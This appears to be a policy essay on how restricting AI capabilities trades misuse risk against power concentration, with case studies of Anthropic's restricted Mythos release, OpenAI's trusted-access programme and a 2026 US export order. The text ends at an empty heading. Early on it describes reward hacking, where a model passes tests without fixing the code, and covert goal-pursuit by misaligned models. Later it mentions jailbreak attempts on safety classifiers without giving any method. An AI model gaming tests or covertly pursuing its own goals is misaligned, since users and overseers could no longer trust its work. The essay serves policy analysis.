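# The control dilemma: why measures against one AI risk can raise another

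## Three AI risks, and how controlling one can raise another

Many of the measures that governments and companies take to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) restrict who may have a dangerous capability. A company may offer a model that is good at finding software flaws only to selected customers. A government may require a licence to export the chips on which such models run. Such a restriction can lower the danger that prompted it, but it also gives whoever controls access power over others who want or need it. The control dilemma is the pattern in which tighter control over a capability lowers one AI risk and gives the controller power that creates another.

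### Misalignment, misuse and power concentration

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. Mild forms are common. For example, a model asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests may write code that passes the tests without fixing the program. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, calls such failures "bounded misalignment", meaning that the model gets the task wrong but its actions are still related to the task. People worry most about a capable system that pretends to do one thing while covertly working toward another. Barak, a computer scientist with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, sees little sign of this in current models but does not rule out that it will emerge.

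Misuse means that people use AI to do serious harm. The system may work exactly as its user wishes, because the problem is the user. Criminals and states already use AI to break into computers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reports that AI-led cyberattacks have taken place on a large scale, some of them for state-sponsored espionage.

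Power concentration means that a few people, companies or governments gain control that others can no longer check. Barak's example is a tax authority staffed by AI agents. Human officials who are ordered to target the government's political opponents can leak the order, report it or resign. The agents would do none of these things. This can happen without any malfunction, and the people giving the orders may hold office legally.

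Some writers group the last two risks together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes "bottom-up" misuse by citizens and "top-down" misuse by those in power, and Amodei similarly separates misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power. This section treats the two risks separately because the same restriction can lower one while raising the other. Power can also concentrate without anyone planning it. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how automation could shift income from workers to the owners of capital until governments no longer depend on their citizens for tax revenue.

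### Target risks and countervailing risks

Measures that reduce one risk but raise another are much older than AI. Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies of them from health and environmental policy in *Risk vs. Risk*. In this field, the "target risk" is the one a measure is meant to reduce, and a "countervailing risk" is one the measure creates or increases.

Car airbags reduced one risk and raised another. They were meant to prevent deaths in frontal crashes, but early airbags inflated with enough force to kill a small person sitting close to them, even in a minor collision. By November 1996 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people, 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers. It had also identified 31 crashes in which the passenger airbag killed a child. The overall total obscures the trade-off on the passenger side, where airbags saved about five people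 for each child they killed, and the people who died were mostly not the people who would have benefited.

Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, plots the regulator's choices as a curve, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. With a given technology, the regulator can only move along the curve. A weaker airbag, for example, kills fewer children but also saves fewer adults. Better technology moves the whole curve outward, so an airbag that senses who is in the seat can save more of both. Wiener advises regulators to seek the largest net reduction in risk. A "do no harm" rule would have banned airbags altogether, and ignoring side effects would have let airbags keep killing children.

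Deaths caused by airbags later became rare. Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that manufacturers began reducing inflation force with 1998 models and that US rules required sensing airbags in all new passenger vehicles by the 2007 model year. A public campaign also moved children to the back seat. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010), airbags had killed more than 290 people in minor and moderate crashes since 1990, but investigators confirmed only two such deaths in 2007 and one in 2008. Frontal airbags had saved about 70,000 lives in the United States by 2019.

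It would be rash to expect AI measures to follow the same course. Airbag regulators learned by counting deaths, the first confirmed in 1991, and took about sixteen years to bring the number close to zero. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, points out that this method fails for the most extreme catastrophes, because they are too rare to learn from and too destructive to wait for. The countervailing risk also has a different source. A government or company with unusual control over AI might use that control to block reform, whereas no manufacturer could use a dangerous airbag to block a rule requiring a safer one. Hadshar warns that power-seeking people in positions of authority might be able to remove safeguards they found inconvenient.

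### The argument in steps

Restricting access to a capability reduces the number of people who might misuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released poison on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Amodei adds that the cult had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. That attempt failed for lack of expertise and resources, even though one member, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology. An AI system that supplied the expertise would increase the number of groups able to succeed.

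The chance of a pathogen attack depends strongly on how many people are able to carry one out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people now have the skill and access to create new pathogens. If, purely for illustration, each of them had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 3% a year. If AI gave the same ability to three million people, the chance would be about 95%. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance for each person and n is the number of people.

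The assumption that newcomers are no more dangerous than today's experts is doubtful, and Amodei thinks it understates the danger. People with the skill to make a weapon seldom want to, and AI would enable many people who want to but lack the skill. He also gives the best reason for hope, which is that disturbed individuals may not have the patience for a process that takes months, but he considers that flimsy protection.

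Having fewer companies develop frontier models, the most capable models of their time, also means fewer unsafe developers. Each company that trains one is another place where a misaligned system could arise, and caution by most of them helps little if one is reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research group that publishes a biology model because it alone believes the benefits outweigh the danger, so the least cautious group decides for everyone. Rivalry adds to the risk because a developer that fears losing its lead has a motive to skimp on safety. Hadshar, in listing the arguments for the opposing view, grants that a sole developer would have no competitor to fear.

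When fewer people hold a capability, each holder has more power over everyone else, who must ask for it, buy it on the holder's terms or do without. AI may make this power unusually hard to resist. Amodei observes that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. A ruler with capable AI needs far fewer people. Amodei extends the worry to democratic governments and to AI companies, his own industry.

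Unless someone can check whoever holds the AI, the measure exchanges one danger for another. Hendrycks and colleagues made most of this argument in 2023. They wrote that governments might keep AI in the hands of a "trusted minority" to prevent terrorism, and that this could become an overcorrection that ends in an entrenched totalitarian regime. Amodei warns that overreacting to AI-driven terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Barak describes a spectrum from control to distribution and doubts that either end is good. A safety charity's researchers, the head of one AI company and a scientist connected with another all see this tension, which is some evidence that it is real, but none of them measures how large it is.

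*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widely spread AI as automatically safe. The outcome depends on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, and the limits institutions impose. Anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration alone has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail.

Not every measure goes through all the steps. Hadshar notes that the race to become the sole holder could make developers more reckless, which would undo part of the first step. She also names measures that lower several risks together, such as audits for tampering with an AI system's goals. These correspond to Wiener's sensing airbag.

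Putting AI in fewer hands gives those who control it more power only if three conditions hold. First, they must be able to withhold something that others need. A company whose model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen gains little power, because hardly any honest customer wants that information. A company that can switch off the model a hospital relies on is in a much stronger position. A control lever is any means of granting, withholding or shutting off an AI capability, and its strength depends on what stops working when someone uses it.

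The controller must also be able to act at its own discretion. One party can physically possess a capability while another has decision authority, the right to decide how to use it. If a cloud company may cut off a customer only on a judge's order, the court has the decision authority, and the company has much less power over that customer than its equipment suggests.

Finally, the people on the other side must lack a ready substitute. A chokepoint is a point of supply that others depend on and cannot easily replace. If three suppliers compete with equally good models, none of them is a chokepoint. Nor is a supplier whose customers could switch to a comparable open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone may download.

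But substitutes are available to bad customers as well as good ones. An open model that frees a hospital from its supplier may also help a terrorist. If everyone has a substitute, a restriction does little to protect the public, though it also gives the controller little power. The outcome is worse when criminals get copies while hospitals, firms and ministries, which have to obey the law, still depend on the controller.

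### An example in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and abuse by whoever controls the capability has a 2% chance. If the two harms are equally bad, their risks can be added. A restriction then takes effect, and it either works as planned or fails because copies spread early.

| | Misuse | Abuse by the controller | Total |
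|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Restriction works | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Copies spread early | 5% | 4% | 9% |

If the restriction works, it is worth having even though the risk of abuse by the controller doubles. If copies spread early, the same restriction leaves everyone worse off than before. Misuse has to fall by more than abuse rises, so a two-point rise in abuse is acceptable only if the restriction brings misuse below 4%. The last row assumes the lopsided case just described. If lawful users could also turn to the copies, abuse might reach only 2.5%, for a total of 7.5%, slightly better than with no restriction.

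A check on the controller changes the result as much as a tighter restriction would. If an outside body held the risk of abuse to 3%, the total risk would be 6% when the restriction works and 8% when copies spread, so even a restriction that fails to stop copies spreading would do no net harm.

Adding the risks is a harmless simplification. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.9%, 6.9% and 8.8%, in the same order. Treating the harms as equal matters more, because if abuse by the controller counts as more than one and a half times as bad as misuse, the restriction makes things worse even when it works. There are arguments for weighting abuse heavily. Hadshar stresses that a regime run by AI systems could outlast the ruler who set it up, and Amodei worries more about the seizure of power than about destruction by small groups. But Hendrycks and colleagues think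 an engineered pandemic could threaten humanity's existence, and a reader who finds that likelier than permanent tyranny will give abuse less weight than misuse.

In real cases, nobody can estimate either column to within a percentage point, and the difference between the first two rows is only one point. The table also leaves out misalignment, which has trade-offs of its own. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats whether efforts to align AI raise the risk of misuse as an open empirical question.

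### Five questions for every case

When probabilities can't be estimated, one can still ask about the factors that determine them. Five questions apply to every measure: what it controls, who holds the control, what else the holder can do with it, who can check the holder, and how long the control lasts.

All five apply to a scenario that Hadshar invented to illustrate power concentration. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Chinese competitors are close behind. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it creates Project Fortress, which brings all American AI development under a classified council. The targeted risk is a foreign rival's lead, but the scenario has the same structure as the control dilemma.

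The project controls every advanced AI system in the country, though a narrower measure might have covered only the few abilities that worried the government. The broader the control, the more people need what the controller has. Control formally belongs to a council of nine officials and company executives. Apex has three of the seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, so it has more influence than its votes alone would give it.

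By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and shapes military purchasing and the distribution of income, none of which it needed in order to stay ahead of China. The president has a check on paper, the power to propose blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival. When the council's economic models predict collapse if the proposal goes ahead, it is quietly dropped. The models are biased towards Apex, but too subtly for outsiders with weaker AI to detect. Barak concludes that oversight bodies need strong AI of their own. However, oversight is also a form of power. Hadshar points out that government supervision of AI companies may make a company's power grab harder and an official's easier, so it also matters who can check the supervisor.

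Project Fortress has no end date. The fear that justified it might have passed within a few years, but by 2035 Apex and its former rival are able to seize the council outright and see no need to. When a restriction expires unless a legislature renews it, its opponents have a fixed occasion to object. Otherwise, they must first gain enough power to reopen the matter, and by then the controller may hold most of the power.

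## Restricted release of models that can find and exploit software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was so good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, they were to use it to repair widely used software. Restricted release means offering a model, or its riskiest abilities, only to selected users. It is the most direct way to limit how many people can misuse a capability.

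Hacking is a harder case for restricted release than biological weapons, because honest customers need the withheld ability too. Almost every organisation runs software, and finding a flaw is much the same work whether the aim is to repair it or to break in. The company releasing the model chooses who gets access, and anyone it leaves out loses a useful way to find flaws in their own software.

### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

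Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the scheme's eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: nine technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. It also gave $4 million in cash to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Of this, $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

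Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaws in these three examples.

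Many other flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic made its announcement. For these it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it had them in April. This is a sensible precaution, but being the first to have such a model also brings power. For some time, one company knew of serious unrepaired holes in software that nearly everyone uses.

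In April, Anthropic said little about how it had chosen the members, beyond their role in building or maintaining critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.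 Without a full list, outsiders cannot check whether the members meet the criteria.

Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 members in June were at most one in a thousand of those. They protected many more people, because a repair to Windows or Linux reaches everyone who installs the update, but those repairs don't help a hospital that relies on software written for it alone.

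### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, aiming to verify people's identities and then admit as many as possible. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), published a week after Glasswing, announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted to replace case-by-case choices with clear criteria and automated identity checks, and thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

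OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, so they could look for flaws, analyse malicious software and test repairs, but the safeguards still blocked activities such as stealing passwords. A limited group responsible for critical infrastructure could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission.

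A rejected applicant lost less under OpenAI's programme than under Anthropic's. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing than GPT-5.5 to do security work but not much more capable, so a rejected applicant could still use the underlying model. In April, organisations outside Glasswing could not use Anthropic's Mythos Preview at all. Although OpenAI objected to central decisions, it still chose who got its most permissive model.

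### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement by releasing one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

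Anthropic released a public version of such a model, Fable 5, less than three months after giving the model to only a handful of organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for Mythos-level abilities in general use, and that as far as it knew no other developer had either. It got around this by having Fable 5's classifiers block requests broadly. They also blocked much legitimate security work, because an attacker's request is hard to tell from a defender's.

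This narrowed the restriction. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet or a drug trial's paperwork no longer depended on Anthropic's list, and only people doing security work (or, for a time, most biology and chemistry) still had to ask for access. The restriction's strength depends on how well the classifiers resist attack. People Anthropic paid to attack them spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first test.

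With the release, Anthropic also introduced a rule that it would keep all customer traffic on models of this class for 30 days. The company has a safety reason for the rule, since attacks spread over many requests are hard to spot one request at a time. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. But some of that traffic concerns flaws in customers' own systems, and customers who object to Anthropic holding it cannot get Mythos 5 from another supplier.

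### The limit that users could not see

One of Fable 5's classifiers guards against distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers. From the first day, requests flagged as distillation went visibly to Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard, aimed at people using Fable 5 to build frontier models, was invisible to users.

The model's system card, a 319-page safety document, gave the details, and the programmer Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less useful, for example by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or adding a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Press reports described a silent switch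 to a weaker model, but Fable 5 would still answer the requests itself. This was harder to detect than a switch, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable 5 had made a mistake or Anthropic had degraded the reply.

AI researchers reacted angrily. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the change "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage", as Fortune (2026) reported. Ball thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI that improves itself, it should stop using its own best model to build frontier AI and let everyone else have it.

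Anthropic agreed the next day to stop hiding the limit, but kept the limit itself. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged hacking requests already did. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. It called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In defence of the limit, the company told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that its terms of service already forbid customers to build competing AI systems, and that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

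The safeguards that keep hacking tools from criminals can also keep research help from competitors. There may be good safety reasons to slow down the least careful developers, and the system card gave one: recent models can speed up their own development. But the company that decides who is careless also profits when rivals fall behind. The public pressure worked because Anthropic had published the policy; otherwise, few people would have noticed a change to 0.03% of traffic.

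### How dangerous the model was

If Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than models already on sale, the restriction gave Anthropic power without protecting anyone. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence. It separates two skills that an attacker needs in turn. The first is finding a flaw, and the second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use the flaw to do something the owner does not allow.

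The jump was large for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

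AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found "a step up over previous frontier models", most clearly in simulated attacks with many stages. In one simulation, the version released in April completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

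The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations that Epoch AI examined, the number of recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Better models may explain only part of this rise, because the organisations were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

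The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before trying Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, and Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

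The restriction looks better than the objection to it suggests, because the skill that clearly jumped, building working exploits, is the one attackers need most, while defenders who want to find and repair flaws could get much of the benefit from models already on sale. Excluded defenders still lost something, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and small teams have little time for false alarms. Penetration testers lost more, since their work depends on exploits.

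The restriction's effect on safety is harder to judge. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but finding a flaw protects no one until somebody repairs it. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and its June announcement gives no number for repairs. OpenAI reported that a different product, Codex Security, had helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws by mid-April.

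### Whether a head start justifies the gatekeeper

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, were among the first partners. A rival outside the programme may be unable to match what they build with the model. Even if Anthropic chose every member for good reasons, its choices gave some security firms an advantage over their competitors.

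Anthropic has since begun competing in that market with Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs. Firms that want to use the restricted abilities in work for their own customers must get Anthropic's approval for each service or product. A security firm may therefore have to explain a new product to a competitor before selling it.

The main reply is that the advantage is temporary and well worth its drawbacks. Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Glasswing gave defenders a "window of time" to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. In June it had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of a 7-month jump. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers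 and defenders would have started at the same time, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who is not part of the programme, judged the restricted release necessary in *Claude Mythos #3*.

Access did widen:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos-level hacking abilities |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | About 200 organisations |
| August 21 | Business customers too, but only through a product that scans their own code and never lets them instruct the model directly |
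| October 6 | Any organisation or individual doing security work may apply |

Independent researchers therefore had to wait six months before they could apply. That is a modest drawback if the partners repaired the worst flaws in the meantime. This argument is weakest for software without a large company behind it. Volunteers maintain much open-source code, and they can receive reports of flaws faster than they can deal with them. Apart from the $4 million in April, nearly all of Anthropic's support for them has come as credits, including a $35 million fund it announced in August. Credits pay for running the model, which can also write repairs, but somebody still has to check those repairs.

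The head start explains a delay in releasing one model, but not the permanent admission system that Anthropic has built. The October programme covers current and future models, and security teams now apply through it to use Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* for advanced cyber work. Each new model may bring a new danger and a new reason for a head start. The wait for any particular ability may be short, but Anthropic will keep deciding who gets access first, with no set end date.

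### What a rejected applicant can do

Anthropic has published detailed rules for its *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest tier, for defensive work, is open to individuals with identity documents, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle tier, for penetration testing and similar work, is open only to organisations, which must supply evidence such as certifications or test reports. The target for decisions is two weeks, though reviews are running late. The highest tier, for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and aircraft software, has no target. The rules are an improvement on April, when most would-be members had no published standard to meet.

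A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic reviews the new application itself, and the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. It may also narrow or withdraw access at any time in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term, but under the October rules it still decides who is admitted.

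A different weakness of OpenAI's automated checks is that they can leave people with no one to persuade, even when the criteria are objective. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being refused. A support employee replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a bug, and a colleague on the same team had been accepted. This is one person's complaint, and OpenAI later moved it to a private support ticket.

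Outsiders have been better able to check claims about the models than decisions about who gets access to them. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who complained that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. AISI did evaluate it, and Epoch AI could compare results from several sources. No outsider has reviewed the applications that Anthropic and OpenAI turned down, and neither company has published how many there were.

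The US government is the only outside body with a stated role in Anthropic's admissions, and it helps review every application to the highest tier. It may catch a dangerous applicant whom Anthropic would have missed, but a foreign power company that Anthropic rejects has little reason to see the US government as a neutral judge. The government has also influenced access outside the application process. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government order led Anthropic to suspend both models for all users.

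## The US order that took two AI models offline

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners, and within hours Anthropic had shut off both for everyone. The department acted under export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. This was the first known use of those rules on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

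### Eighteen days

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the central passage. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees.

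The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

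Talks in Washington on June 15 ended without an agreement. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, but only to organisations on a list attached to his letter. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government now decided who could use Anthropic's best hacking model, a choice Anthropic had made itself for two months.

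Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, so the order was in effect for 18 days. He announced the decision in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and Anthropic confirmed it the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General release | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Suspended | Suspended |
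| June 26 | Still suspended | Over 100 US organisations approved by the government |
| July 1 | General release | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms remain secret. Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or it thinks Anthropic has broken its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and did not promise the company notice, a hearing or an appeal.

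### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs its export licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can publish a rule that applies to everyone, or it can privately notify one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The private notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment, naming particular Chinese customers, and the letters have often preceded public restrictions. Anthropic's letter was far broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

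US export rules also cover "deemed exports" inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. This makes sense for a blueprint, because someone who has studied it can take the knowledge home. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as a foreign person, but US citizens and permanent residents do not.

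The difficulty for the government is that an ordinary user of Fable 5 only sends questions and gets answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The bureau itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

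Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the bureau told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the bureau already had that power.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that some of a hacking model's answers might qualify. That would justify keeping dangerous answers from foreigners. To justify withholding every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were unreliable, which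 was what the two sides disagreed about. Commerce could also point to distillation by foreign rivals, a danger that Anthropic itself has often warned of.

Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Neither is a very good explanation for why the order also covered Britain and Canada, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers to reach every foreign person regardless of country.

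### Who could review the order

Commerce did not publish the letter. Until Bloomberg obtained and printed it on June 16, the public relied mainly on the description given by Anthropic, which was disputing the order.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court. It negotiated, although it was already suing the government over another matter. Its customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada who lost access. On June 23 Legion asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. That seems overstated for the loss of a model that had been on sale for three days, with Opus 4.8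 still available, but nobody could tell Legion how long the loss would last.

Other parts of the government had no formal chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve "is informed" letters. An application to export one product may therefore face more scrutiny than an order that stops a product worldwide.

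Members of Congress questioned the order but could not compel a quick answer. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter asking what tests lay behind the order, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what would persuade the department to lift the controls, and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. Kessler settled the interagency question when he appeared a month later, but he defended the approach, saying that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

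### An emergency brake or a weapon against a critic

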